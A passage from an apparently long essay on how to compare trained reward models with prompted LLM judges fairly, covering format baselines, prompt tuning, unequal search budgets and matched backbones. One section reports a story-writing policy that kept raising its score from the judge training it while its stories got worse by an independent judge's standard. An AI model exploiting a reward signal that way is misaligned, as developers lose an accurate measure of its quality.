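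The paper by Wang and colleagues was another of the seven. Its October 2025 version is effectively a reply, though not presented as one. It includes the format-only baseline "for a fairer comparison", and its abstract reports that 8.6 points of the gain on MATH500 go beyond format.

The same paper contains a tougher baseline that uses no training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 51.0% on MATH500 with no examples in its prompt and 59.2% with four standard ones. With the single training problem and a model-written solution in the prompt, it scored 75.4%. Training on that problem raised the score to 79.2%. Training therefore added 28.2 points over the model with no examples, but only 3.8 over the model prompted with the training problem. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the gain over the prompted version was 13.8 points, so prompting does not always come this close to training.

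Lyu rescored both models with one tolerant parser, which is the kind of test the commenter wanted. Most of the gain disappeared for the 7-billion-parameter pairs. But Lyu did not reproduce any published evaluation, so this doesn't settle how much of the gain in the seven papers was real. *Mirage or Method* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) revisits several of the same surprising claims and links the conflicting conclusions to how well a model already suits its task.

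### The untrained judge has not seen the labels

The argument against using the untrained judge as a baseline is that a reward model may outscore it only because it has learned the benchmark's labelling convention. Preference labels depend partly on convention, unlike the marking of a mathematical answer. When a request is dangerous, for example, one group of labellers may prefer a short refusal and another a refusal with an explanation. The reward model's training data often follow a convention similar to the benchmark's, so the model can learn it without getting any better at spotting errors.

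Developers can reasonably reply that a company trying to predict its users' preferences needs a model that has learned their convention, and that an untrained judge is worse for that job because it hasn't. The objection is stronger when a paper claims that its method produces a better judge in general.

A developer can test the broader claim in two ways. One is to write the convention into the untrained judge's prompt, much as *Auto-Rubric* did with its written criteria. The other is to test both models on labels from a different source, where knowing the training convention should help less.

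### A judge trained on Reddit votes

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* is a useful case because its labels are largely a matter of taste. The researchers took pairs of stories Reddit users had written for the same prompt and treated the story with more votes as the better one. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge, which they call Gold, on 21,000 of these pairs. Gold agreed with the votes on 79% of another 1,000 pairs. They then trained the smaller judges on Gold's verdicts instead of the votes.

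The researchers tried several ways to train a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasons before its verdict, and measured how often it agreed with Gold.

| Training | Agreement with Gold (%) |
|---|---|
| None (the untrained judge) | 60.0 |
| STaR: the model learns from its own successful reasoning | 60.7 |
| Distillation: it learns from reasoning written by Qwen3-32B | 64.7 |
| GRPO: reinforcement learning that rewards correct verdicts | 83.2 |

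Format probably explains little of the 23.2 points between the first row and the last. The researchers caution that they cannot rule out format bias in the untrained judges. But the judge here is Qwen3-4B, which gave readable verdicts on every item in *SLMJury*. STaR and distillation would also both have taught it the format, yet they added only 0.7 and 4.7 points, with a standard error of about 1.5 on each score. GRPO apparently taught the judge mostly Gold's preferences.

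The trained judge's advantage in predicting the votes themselves is uncertain, because Gold disagrees with the votes on 21% of pairs. A judge that agrees with Gold on 83.2% of pairs could agree with the votes on anywhere from 62% to 96%, depending on how often it and the votes differ from Gold on the same pairs. For the untrained judge, the range is 39% to 81%. If each judge's disagreements with Gold are independent of Gold's disagreements with the votes, the trained judge agrees with the votes on 69% of pairs and the untrained judge on 56%, so the gain is about 13 points instead of 23.

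The researchers also used these judges to train policies to write stories. The policy wrote two stories for each prompt, the judge chose one, and the policy learned to write more like that one. Gold then compared the policies' stories, and the researchers calculated Elo ratings from its choices. When the judges reasoned before choosing, the trained judge's policy reached a higher peak rating than the untrained judge's policy but was 41 points behind it at step 460.

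That late reversal rests on a single measurement. Ten steps earlier, the trained judge's policy led 577 to 414. On an Elo scale, that 163-point lead means winning about 72% of comparisons, while the 41-point lead in the reversal means winning about 56%. The ratings were changing too much for the last one to be strong evidence. The decline of the trained judge's policy is better established. Between steps 320 and 460, its rating from Gold fell from 803 to 501, while its rating from the judge that was training it rose from 1,808 to 1,972. The policy was getting better at scoring well with its own judge while its stories got worse by Gold's standard.

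Judges that answered without reasoning benefited more from training, and the trained judge's policy stayed ahead throughout the run. By peak rating, the reasoning judge was better before training (542 against 476) but worse after it (803 against 961). The trained reasoning judges still agreed with Gold more often on the fixed pairs at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

This reversal held in most of the other settings. Across eight combinations of judge size and policy size, the trained answer-only judge produced a higher peak than the trained reasoning judge in seven. The average gap was 126 Elo points, and the confidence interval excluded zero in five cases. Similarly, within a single training run, a reasoning judge saved after 250 steps trained a better policy than the version saved after 300 steps, although it agreed with Gold on fewer pairs (79.2% versus 82.3%). Reasoning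 may not be the cause of the reversal, because the reasoning judges learned by GRPO and the answer-only judges by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates the correct verdict.

All these ratings depend on Gold, which is itself an answer-only Qwen3 model and may give higher ratings to policies whose judges resemble it. The researchers checked this by having another model, Qwen3-235B, compare 80 pairs of stories. It chose the answer-only judge's policy in 42 of them (52.5%, 95% interval 42% to 63%), which is inconclusive. Policies also got high ratings despite a lack of variety in their stories. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the answer-only judge's best policy had the same opening line.

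The trained judges also have an advantage over the untrained ones because they learned from Gold's verdicts, and Gold then rated their policies. The results are good evidence that training moves a policy towards Gold's preferences, but human readers would have to compare the stories to show whether they are better.

### The steps in RM-R1

*RM-R1* shows how much each step contributes to its gain over the untrained judge. The backbone is Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and the scores are averages over the four sections of RewardBench.

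| Version | What changes | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge | | 85.8 | |
| Reinforcement learning | The weights, with rewards for a correct verdict and a correct format | 89.5 | +3.7 |
| Rubrics added | The prompt, which now asks for criteria before the verdict | 90.1 | +0.6 |
| Task categories added | The prompt, which now treats chat and reasoning tasks differently | 90.8 | +0.7 |
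| Distillation added before reinforcement learning | The weights, with reasoning from stronger models, and no format reward | 91.4 | +0.6 |

Reinforcement learning accounts for two-thirds of the total, even though *RM-R1* describes it as insufficient on its own. This step rewards format as well as correct verdicts, so its contribution can't be attributed to better judging alone. A version trained only on format would have helped separate the two. The section scores provide partial evidence. Reasoning rose from 86.3 to 94.4, but ordinary chat fell from 95.8 to 92.5. Fixing the format alone should not have lowered any section's score, so training must have changed some verdicts.

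The next two steps change the prompt during both training and testing. The table has only one score for the untrained judge, so it can't show how much the same prompts would have improved that judge's score.

In the last step, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the reasoning for just under 9,000 comparisons and reached the wrong verdict on about a quarter of them. OpenAI's o3, given the correct answers, then rewrote the reasoning for those cases. The trained judge started from the same weights as the untrained one, but it learned partly from the judgement of two stronger models.

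Each of the last three gains is also about as large as the noise. The standard error is about 0.6 points given the section sizes, and by Sida Wang's rule of thumb, the standard error of a difference is similar. The three gains total 1.9 points, which is harder to attribute to chance. *RM-R1* reports that distillation helped "across all axes", but the reasoning score fell from 96.3 to 95.2.

The gain from distillation also depends on when it is added. In a separate table, the model scores 89.0 on RewardBench after distillation alone, 3.2 points above the untrained judge, although the new prompt may account for some of that. Reinforcement learning then adds the remaining 2.4. Distillation therefore adds 3.2 points as the first step and 0.6 as the last, so its gain overlaps with that of reinforcement learning, as the gains from training and voting did in the invented paper. Reinforcement learning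 also uses about 64,000 more training examples, so the 2.4 points reflect more data as well as a different algorithm.

That table also bears on the question of convention, because it includes models trained to give the verdict with no reasoning. Trained on the full data, such a model scores 90.9 on RewardBench, half a point below the full RM-R1. On RMB, a benchmark covering 49 real-world scenarios, it scores 65.9 against 73.0. A verdict-only model trained on just the 9,000 distillation examples scores 2.1 points lower on RewardBench but 1.0 point higher on RMB. The extra labels seem to have taught the model something that RewardBench rewards and RMB does not, which would fit with learning a convention, though a one-point change between two training runs could easily be chance. Training on the same 9,000 examples with the written reasoning included gives a score of 72.0 on RMB, 5.1 points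 higher than with verdicts alone. Learning to reason therefore seems to have carried over to new labels better than learning the verdicts did, but Claude and o3 wrote the reasoning, so part of the advantage may come from those models.

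## How much tuning a prompted judge is owed

*RM-R1* reports a single score for the untrained judge, which does not show how much a better prompt alone would have helped. Few people would object in principle to tuning the judge's prompt before the comparison, but how long to tune it and which data to allow are less obvious.

### Settings that leave the weights alone

A developer can reword the judge's instructions, add a rubric (a list of criteria), or ask for reasoning before the verdict. They can also run each comparison in both orders, change the score scale, show the judge labelled examples, give it a reference answer for comparison, or change the parser that extracts the verdict.

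*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) measures several of these changes on small Qwen3 models. The researchers used RewardBench and showed the judge every pair in both orders. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter model, averaged over the four sections of the benchmark:

| Change to the plain prompt | Accuracy (%) | Compute (plain prompt = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 1.0 |
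| Vote over three judgements | 80.0 | 3.0 |
| Seven labelled examples | 83.6 | 8.2 |
| Rubric | 84.0 | 1.3 |
| Reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.3 | 1.4 |
| Thinking mode | 89.7 | 1.8 |

Qwen3's thinking mode makes the model write out its reasoning first. It did best overall, but a fair comparison has to count the compute used to generate the extra text. Rubrics did best on safety, where they raised accuracy from 84.2% to 95.3%. However, the researchers wrote a separate rubric for each subset of RewardBench, and the safety rubrics describe what a correct refusal looks like. This comes close to telling the judge the benchmark's labelling convention. Rubrics also lowered the safety accuracy of the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, from 47.8% to 44.0%.

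Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025), in *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, ran a much larger search. They combined seven open models, 80 prompts, four temperatures and a choice of one or both answer orders, for a total of 4,480 possible judges. To save money, they tried all of them on 400 comparisons with human votes, the best 1,200 on 1,200 comparisons, and the best 400 on 3,548. The search cost about $2,000.

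The output format mattered almost as much as the choice of model, and asking for two scores from 0 to 10 worked best. Averaging over both orders helped, while higher temperatures hurt. Labelled examples helped the larger models but made those below 10 billion parameters worse.

The gain from the whole search is less clear. On 3,000 held-out comparisons, where random guessing scores 33% because ties are possible, the best small, medium and large judges agreed with people 45%, 47% and 49% of the time. Salinas and colleagues don't report how an untuned prompt scored on these comparisons. But in an earlier experiment on a random sample from the same dataset, Qwen2.5 models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters scored 45%, 48% and 50% with a default prompt. The samples differ, and the default prompt may already have been good, but these results give little sign that searching through 4,480 judges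 produced a better judge.

### A good prompt for one model may be a bad one for another

*REIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is the widest test of judging methods. It first tested 38 language models with a plain prompt that asks which answer is better. It then tested 25 open models with 15 protocols, which are judging procedures made up of one or more prompts. The models judged 1,030 human-labelled pairs of answers from four datasets, with each pair shown in both orders.

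The plain prompt averaged 66.2% over the 25 models. The best protocol, PrePair, averaged 67.9% by having the judge analyse each answer separately before comparing them. Six others were also significantly better than the plain prompt, but six were significantly worse, and the worst averaged 60.8%. Many of the worse protocols were elaborate and expensive to run, so adding steps to a baseline prompt may weaken it.

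The gains look larger when each model gets the protocol that suits it best, ranging from 2.5 to 9.4 points and averaging about 5.5. But Liu and colleagues chose the best of 14 alternatives separately on each dataset, using the same labels that produced the scores. Some of the 5.5 points must therefore be luck, and a developer who had to choose a protocol in advance would gain less.

A well-known prompt doesn't guarantee a strong baseline either. GPT-4o scored 85.7% with the plain prompt but 81.1% to 83.0% with the prompts from three popular chatbot benchmarks. The ranking varies by dataset, and on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human votes, all three beat the plain prompt by 3 to 4 points. The plain prompt comes from the team that built two of the other datasets, which may have given it an advantage on those two, but it also won on a summarisation dataset.

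Reasoning before the verdict has helped some judges and hurt others. In REIFE, asking for an explanation first lowered average accuracy by 0.6 points, and Salinas and colleagues also found that explanations hurt. But thinking mode added more than 10 points for Qwen3-4B, probably because Qwen3 was trained to reason at length, while most of the older models were only following an instruction to explain themselves. Salinas and colleagues warned that their conclusions could change with reasoning models. A prompt that was well tuned for a 2024 model may therefore be a poor choice for a current one.

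Prompt tuning can also be too weak to change the result of a comparison. OffsetBias, a generative reward model trained from Llama 3 8B, scored 80.7% in REIFE, against 62.1% for its untrained backbone. Even when protocols were chosen from 15 using the test labels, the backbone gained only 8.7 points, less than half of the 18.6-point gain from training. By contrast, Prometheus 2 scored 65.2%, and its backbone, Mixtral 8x7B, beat it without any prompt tuning, scoring 70.3% with the plain prompt.

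### A debate judge and its rewritten baseline

*Adversarial Multi-Agent Evaluation of Large Language Models through Iterative Debates* (Bandi and Harrasse, 2024) proposed a more elaborate judge called SAMRE (Single Advocate Multi-Round Evaluation). Two copies of a language model act as advocates, each defending one answer, while a judge gives them feedback and scores both sides on six criteria. The debate runs for up to four rounds but stops early if the judge favours the same answer twice in a row. The average scores decide the verdict, and an optional jury votes at the end. Without the jury, SAMRE's reported gains over a single prompt were about 6% to 8% for most of the models tested.

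In January 2025, Tyler Burleigh argued in *Challenging SAMRE* that this single prompt was a straw man. The prompt asked the model to add up its own scores, which language models often get wrong. It didn't clearly ask for reasoning before scoring, and it included a criterion about rebutting an opponent, although the answers were not written for a debate. Burleigh's revised prompt put clear tags around each part, listed five criteria, and asked for a short analysis before each score on a scale of 1 to 10. A program then averaged the scores.

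Burleigh sampled 300 comparisons from MT-Bench and ran all three methods with GPT-4o mini. The simplest measure was the share of verdicts that matched the human one. Krippendorff's alpha corrects agreement for chance, so 0 means chance level and 1 means perfect agreement. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how well two yes-or-no classifications match, in this case on whether the first answer won.

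| Method | Agreement (%) | Alpha | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper's baseline prompt | 62.8 | 0.321 | 0.417 |
| SAMRE without a jury | 67.0 | 0.369 | 0.401 |
| Rewritten baseline prompt | 68.4 | 0.411 | 0.482 |

The rewritten prompt came first on all three measures. SAMRE beat the paper's baseline on two but did slightly worse on MCC, perhaps because the MCC calculation counts a tie as a loss for the first answer. Burleigh concluded that SAMRE does not perform better than a well-engineered baseline.

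The lead over SAMRE, however, is just 1.4 points, or about four comparisons. Even if the two methods had differed on only those four, with the rewritten prompt right on all of them, an exact test would give a p-value of 0.125. Any further disagreements would weaken the evidence. Burleigh calls the differences in alpha significant but reports no significance test.

The number of comparisons is also uncertain. It can't be 300, because no whole number out of 300 gives 62.8% or 68.4%. Burleigh's code drops comparisons that caused errors, and a total of 285 would fit all three figures. With 285 comparisons, each score has a standard error of about 2.8 points. By Sida Wang's rule of thumb, the true difference between the rewritten prompt and SAMRE could then be anywhere from 4 points in SAMRE's favour to 7 points in the rewritten prompt's favour.

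The code for the weak baseline has a more serious problem. The prompt in the original paper, as Burleigh quotes it, uses the plain words "question", "answer_1" and "answer_2" as placeholders. Burleigh's code replaces the last two with the actual answers but leaves "question" as it is. The weak baseline therefore had to choose between two answers without being given the user's question, which the other two methods received. This mistake may account for some of their lead over the weak baseline, perhaps most of it.

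SAMRE had a smaller handicap of the same kind. Its advocates were supposed to see their side's earlier arguments, but the code gave them only the literal string "team_arguments". This could have made the later rounds less useful, though the advocates still saw the judge's feedback and the opponent's last argument.

The weak baseline also judged each pair only once, while the rewritten baseline ran for as many rounds as SAMRE, which is at least two. The extra rounds probably made little difference, because Burleigh set the temperature to zero, where repeated calls give nearly the same text. Any advantage from extra calls would have gone to SAMRE, which makes four calls to the model per round (two defences, one piece of feedback and one set of scores), while the rewritten baseline makes one.

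The re-test therefore can't show that the original baseline prompt was badly written, because Burleigh didn't run that prompt correctly. It also can't show that the rewritten prompt is more accurate than SAMRE. It shows only that, with one model, a simple prompt did about as well as a debate that used four times as many calls. This still weakens the case for SAMRE, since a developer would want a clear gain from the extra calls. In REIFE, the two debate protocols, in which one model plays several roles, also failed to beat a plain prompt. They averaged 62.4% and 62.3%, about 4 points below it.

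The mistake is visible because Burleigh published the code. Anyone could settle the remaining question by adding the missing braces around "question" and rerunning the code.

### How unequal search creates a gap

Even if every prompt is free of mistakes, a baseline will look worse than it is if it gets fewer attempts. Suppose that a judge's accuracy varies from prompt to prompt, following a normal distribution with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 2. An author who tries one prompt should expect a score of 70. The expected score of the best prompt rises with the number of attempts:

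| Prompts tried | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 |
| 5 | 72.3 |
| 20 | 73.7 |
| 40 | 74.3 |
| 80 | 74.9 |

An author who reports the best of 20 prompts for a new method but tries only one for the baseline would report an average gain of 3.7 points even if the two methods were identical. Many of the gains reward-model papers report are no larger than this.

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed a way to make the size of the search visible. Authors usually have the validation scores of everything they tried, and they can use these to estimate the best score they would have expected from a smaller search. If V is the score of a random attempt, the chance that all n attempts score at most v is P(V ≤ v)^n. The expected best score is therefore

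E[best of n] = Σ_v v × [P(V ≤ v)^n − P(V < v)^n],

where the sum runs over the observed scores, and the probabilities are the shares of attempts that scored at most v or below v.

For example, suppose five prompts score 66, 69, 70, 71 and 74. The best of two random attempts is 74 with probability 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, 71 with probability 0.8² − 0.6² = 0.28, and so on down to 66 with probability 0.04. The expected best of two is 71.4, compared with an average of 70 for a single attempt. Authors can plot the expected best of n for every n up to the number of attempts they made, so that readers can compare two methods at the same n.

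Which method scores higher can depend on how many settings are tried. Dodge and colleagues tried 50 random settings each for logistic regression and a small neural network on a sentiment task. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy in searches of fewer than 10 trials, and the neural network did better in larger ones. Reporting only the best result for each model would have hidden this change.

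*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) criticised the method. In the example above, the formula gives 72.9 for the best of five, although the best of the five attempts scored 74. The estimate is biased downwards because the formula samples from the observed scores with replacement, so it includes searches that miss the best prompt and draw another one twice. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021) compared three estimators and found that the two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which model was better. The bias therefore seems tolerable for comparing methods. The formula also assumes independent random attempts, which is a bigger problem for prompts because people usually write a new one after seeing how the last one failed.

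Some of the gain from searching also disappears on new data, because the winning prompt's validation score is partly luck. If half of the variance in validation scores is noise, about half of the 3.7-point gain should disappear. On 400 validation items, a score of 70% has a standard error of 2.3 points, so a spread of 2 points between prompts could easily be mostly noise. Authors should choose the prompt on validation data and report its score on separate test data.

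*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it can be to confirm such a gain. Its method, RubricForge, repeatedly rewrites a rubric for a frozen 7-billion-parameter judge, using records of AI agents' work labelled as successes or failures. On simulated customer-service tasks, the rewriting raised agreement with the labels from 65.4% to 76.9% on validation data. But on test data, the new rubric beat a generic hand-written one by only three records, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.248).

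Quinn and colleagues put more weight on false passes, where the judge marks a failed task as a success. They have good reason to, since a false pass could lead a developer to release a broken agent. The false-pass rate fell from 17.3% to 11.5%, a reduction of a third, though they describe it as roughly half. This reduction comes from the same three records as the gain in agreement, so the evidence for it is just as weak.

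### Should the judge get the reward model's labels?

RubricForge requires labels, like most systematic ways of improving a prompt. The obvious source is the reward model's training data. Whether a fair baseline may use those labels depends on what the baseline is for, and people disagree about that.

The case against tuning the judge is that it is supposed to show what a developer could do without training. If its rubric was selected using thousands of labelled comparisons, the judge has learned from those comparisons too, even though its weights haven't changed. When a paper's main contribution is a new dataset, tuning the judge on that dataset would hide the dataset's value, because both sides of the comparison would benefit from it.

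The argument for tuning the judge on the same labels is that a developer who already has them can use them either to train a reward model or to improve a prompt. If only the reward model gets the labels, its lead combines the value of having the data with the value of changing the weights. This developer already has the data, so they need to know only the value of changing the weights.

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They asked frozen judges to compare two answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity and correctness, then used labels to learn how much weight each attribute should have in the final verdict. This method, which they call reweighting, fits only a small statistical model on top of the judge's answers. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same judges on labels from the same 17 data sources.

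| Accuracy on held-out pairs (%) | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen judge, no labels | 63.8 | 66.7 | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Fine-tuned, 256 labels per source | 65.7 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 64.8 |
| Reweighted, 256 labels per source | 67.8 | 70.8 | 72.5 | 70.2 |
| Fine-tuned, all labels | 72.9 | 73.5 | 75.7 | 68.5 |
| Reweighted, all labels | 69.5 | 71.6 | 74.3 | 72.0 |

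Qwen3.5-4B fine-tuned on all the labels beat the frozen judge by about 9 points when the judge had no labels, but by only about 3.5 points when it had the same labels. More than half of the apparent benefit of training therefore came from access to the labels. With 256 labels per source, the frozen judges did better than the fine-tuned ones in all four cases.

This comparison favours reweighting in two ways. First, reweighting needs 174 calls per pair because it judges each attribute separately in both orders, although Cao and colleagues also tested a six-attribute version that needs 12. Second, fine-tuning on 256 labels per source made two of the four judges less accurate. There may have been too few labels, or the fine-tuning settings may have been poor, in which case the trained model was the under-tuned side.

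It is best to report the judge's score both with and without the labels. Comparing the reward model with the judge that lacks them measures the combined effect of the data and the training, while comparing it with the judge that has them measures what the training adds beyond the data. If a paper has room for only one comparison, it should use the judge without labels for a claim about a dataset and the judge with labels for a claim about a training method. Neither the judge nor the reward model should use the benchmark's own test labels, since that would mean fitting to the test.

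Reference answers raise a related problem because they can add knowledge that the judge lacks. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested 11 open models on five datasets. Their own prompt without references averaged 73.7%. Adding references written by GPT-4o and detailed instructions for using them raised the average to 79.1%. An older prompt that supplied GPT-4o's references with less guidance averaged only 74.0%. The gain therefore required both the detailed instructions and the help from a stronger model.

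A reference answer helps a judge only if it is correct. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had experts mark answers to finance, mathematics and reasoning questions. They measured agreement between judges and experts with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. On questions GPT-4o could answer, kappa was 0.46 with no reference, 0.69 with a human-written reference and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one.

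A prompted judge should get reference answers only if they would be available in real use. A developer can write them in advance for a fixed set of exam questions, but not for live conversations. If the judge gets them, the paper should also report results for a reward model that had the same references, or at least say that the judge had extra information.

### When can the tuning stop?

Authors have good reasons to want a limit on tuning. A critic can always ask for one more prompt without doing the work of testing it, and a paper with ten baselines would need ten searches. The returns also diminish quickly. In the example with a mean of 70, going from 1 prompt to 20 adds 3.7 points, but going from 20 to 40 adds only 0.6.

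The argument against letting authors set the limit is that they benefit from stopping early. They also know their own method best, so they may tune the judge less thoroughly without realizing it. And 0.6 points can matter, because some papers claim gains of only 1 or 2 points.

This suggests that the right amount of tuning depends on the size of the claimed lead. For OffsetBias's lead of 18.6 points, a handful of sensible prompts would be enough to show that prompting can't close the gap. For a lead of 1.5 points, the author should keep trying prompts until doubling the number tried is likely to add much less than 1.5 points. The author would also need a test set large enough to detect a lead that small.

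A simpler rule is to give the reward model and the judge the same tuning budget. If the authors tried 20 configurations of their reward model, they would try 20 prompts for the judge, or as many prompts as the same amount of compute allows. Nobody has to decide when a prompt is good enough, and a reviewer can check whether the authors followed the rule. With the curves from *Show Your Work*, readers can also compare the two at whatever budget they have.

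An equal budget accounts for how much authors searched but not how well. Suppose the 20 prompts are small variations on one another, so that their scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 2. The best of the 20 would then be expected to score 70.9 instead of 73.7, a loss of 2.8 points for the baseline even though the author followed the rule.

The tuning budget is also hard to count. Researchers often spend months developing a method before running the experiments in the paper, and the total rarely includes those earlier attempts. Matching compute doesn't solve this, and it could allow thousands of prompt trials because each one uses so little. With a small validation set, many of the top prompts would then score well by luck.

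An equal budget is still a better starting point than no rule, provided the search covers substantially different prompts. Authors could include the strongest published ones, such as the best protocols from REIFE, and ask someone who believes in prompted judges to write another. They should also publish every prompt they tried, with its validation score. That would be a change from past practice. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 language-processing conference against their list of what authors should report about experiments, and none included everything on it.

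## Matching backbones and data between trained reward models

Papers that propose a reward model usually compare it with prompted judges and other trained reward models. The other trained models tend to come from different labs, so they differ from the new one in backbone, training data and method all at once. Careful tuning can't correct for these differences if one model has a much better backbone or much better training data.

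### Forty backbones and one recipe

*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi et al., 2025) measured how much a reward model's performance depends on its starting model. Llama 3 was the default choice at the time, and about half of the 30 best models on RewardBench in December 2024 were built on it.

The researchers trained scalar reward models from 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters, all on the same small set of human comparisons. They searched over ten learning rates separately for each backbone, saved the model every 20 steps, and kept the version that did best on validation data. They then repeated the study with regression models, which predict ratings for qualities such as coherence and correctness.

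Within each of three size groups, replacing Llama with the best backbone raised the RewardBench score by between 3% and 14% in relative terms, with no change to the method or the data. A model that scores 80 would gain 2.4 to 11.2 points. Models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families consistently beat Llama.

The amount of post-training matters too. Ahrabian and colleagues trained reward models from six checkpoints that all descend from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B:

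| Starting checkpoint | Post-training before reward-model training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 72.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Meta's own | 83.2 |
| Hermes 3 | Supervised fine-tuning, then preference training | 81.1 |
| Tulu 3, first stage | Supervised fine-tuning | 84.2 |
| Tulu 3, second stage | Preference training added | 81.6 |
| Tulu 3, final | Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks added | 80.2 |

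Meta's instruction tuning adds 10.3 points here. That is also a relative gain of 14%, but between two versions of one model rather than between different model families, as before. Most of the gain comes from safety, which rose from 64.7 to 84.6, and hard chat, which rose from 53.7 to 68.2.

The Tulu results are more surprising because the later training stages made the model a worse backbone by 4 points. Each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the choice of test questions probably doesn't explain the decline, although variation between training runs might explain some of it. A paper that gives its backbone only as "Tulu 3 8B" therefore leaves out the training stage, which could affect the score more than the paper's new method does.

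Ahrabian and colleagues caution that results might differ with larger datasets, and there is some evidence that they do. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained eight reward models, seven of them on the same 26 million comparisons. The model built on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 85.8 over seven benchmarks, against 79.3 for the one built on Qwen3 8B, which is about a year newer. Among smaller models the gap disappears, with 77.1 for Llama 3.2 3B and 77.8 for Qwen3 4B. A backbone's effect on scores seems to depend on the data and the model's size, so researchers can't correct for it by subtracting the same amount from every result.

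### Why a new method on a newer backbone proves little

Suppose an existing method scores 80 on a Llama backbone, and a paper reports 86 for a new method on a newer backbone. If the existing method would have scored 87 on the newer backbone, the new method is a point worse than the existing one. This is possible, since Ahrabian and colleagues found that a better backbone alone can add more than 7 points.

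Training a reward model with the existing method on the newer backbone would show whether the gain comes from the new method or from the backbone. Training another with the new method on the old backbone would show whether the improvement depends on the starting model.

Researchers can estimate a backbone's effect without the extra runs. Ahrabian and colleagues predicted reward-model scores from the number of parameters and four public benchmark results (two on coding, one on toxic language and one on following instructions). The mean error was 3.2%, and it fell to 1.7% when they added estimates of what was in each backbone's pretraining data. Such predictions are useful for choosing which backbones to try, but they can't replace the extra runs for the many papers that claim gains no larger than the error.

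An apparent advance can look much smaller when reward models share a backbone. Liu and colleagues compared several reward models based on Gemma 2 27B, some with modified loss functions. Two of these, LDL and QRM, scored 95.0 and 94.4 on RewardBench, slightly above the 94.3 of Skywork's own model, which used the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. But across seven benchmarks they averaged 71.0 and 65.0, compared with 71.2 for Skywork's model. Skywork has an interest in this comparison, and the researchers say the result may not hold for other model series. Even so, it gives reason to distrust a lead of half a point on one benchmark.

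The same paper found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a backbone, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. A results table with five models from that list may therefore be little more informative than a table with two.

A newer backbone can still be the right choice for a reward model, although when the reward model is used to train a policy, it may matter whether the two come from the same model family.

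### Comparisons that change one thing

Some researchers do keep the backbone and the data fixed. One such design compares explicit and implicit reward models. An explicit reward model is the scalar kind, which applies its extra layer u to the final internal state h for prompt x and answer y:

r(x, y) = u · h(x, y).

An implicit reward model has no extra layer. Its reward is based on how much likelier the answer is under the trained model π than under a reference copy π_ref from before the training:

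r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

where β is a constant. Either reward can go into the Bradley–Terry loss. Researchers can therefore train both kinds from the same language model, on the same pairs and with the same loss, and change only the formula for the reward.

In such comparisons, implicit reward models tend to generalise worse than explicit ones, especially when the test answers are worded differently from the training answers. The implicit reward depends on the probability of each particular word, so learning that one answer is good may not raise the score of a paraphrase. An explicit model computes its reward from an internal state that may be similar for both wordings.

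The evidence is against the idea that implicit models do badly because they must be able to write a good answer as well as recognise one, though a looser comparison could easily have led to that explanation. Even in this comparison, the match is not quite perfect, because the explicit model has a new layer to train and the two kinds may need different learning rates.

Researchers sometimes have to create matched data. Bradley–Terry training needs comparisons between answers, while regression needs a rating for each answer. Public datasets did not offer adequately matched versions of both, so any test of one method against the other also reflected differences between datasets. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) added human comparisons to a dataset that already had ratings, which allowed the first head-to-head test on matched data. The answers were the same for both methods, but a comparison and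 a pair of ratings still don't carry exactly the same information.

The same problem is larger in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, which trains generative reward models. A judge that picks between two answers can be right by luck. On HelpSteer3, where the human annotators explained their choices, about 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts came with a flawed critique, compared with 44% for a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1.

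The proposed training method gives a reward of −1 for an unreadable output, 0 for a wrong verdict and 1 + λP for a correct one. P is 1 if the main points of the model's critique match those of the human critique closely enough, and 0 otherwise. The weight λ ranges from 0 to 1, and setting it to 0 gives the matched baseline, a model rewarded only for its verdicts and format. The researchers trained a small Llama backbone and a small Qwen backbone on the HelpSteer3 comparisons with each reward. On both backbones, the version with the critique reward moved ahead after about 70 steps and stayed ahead.

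The two versions have the same backbone, comparisons and algorithm, but one also uses human critiques and GPT-5-mini, which decides whether two critiques match. GPT-5-mini was right on 86% of 49 hand-labelled examples. The experiment is good evidence that critiques help, but weaker evidence for this way of using them, because the baseline never saw the critiques. A stricter baseline would learn from the same human critiques by ordinary supervised training.

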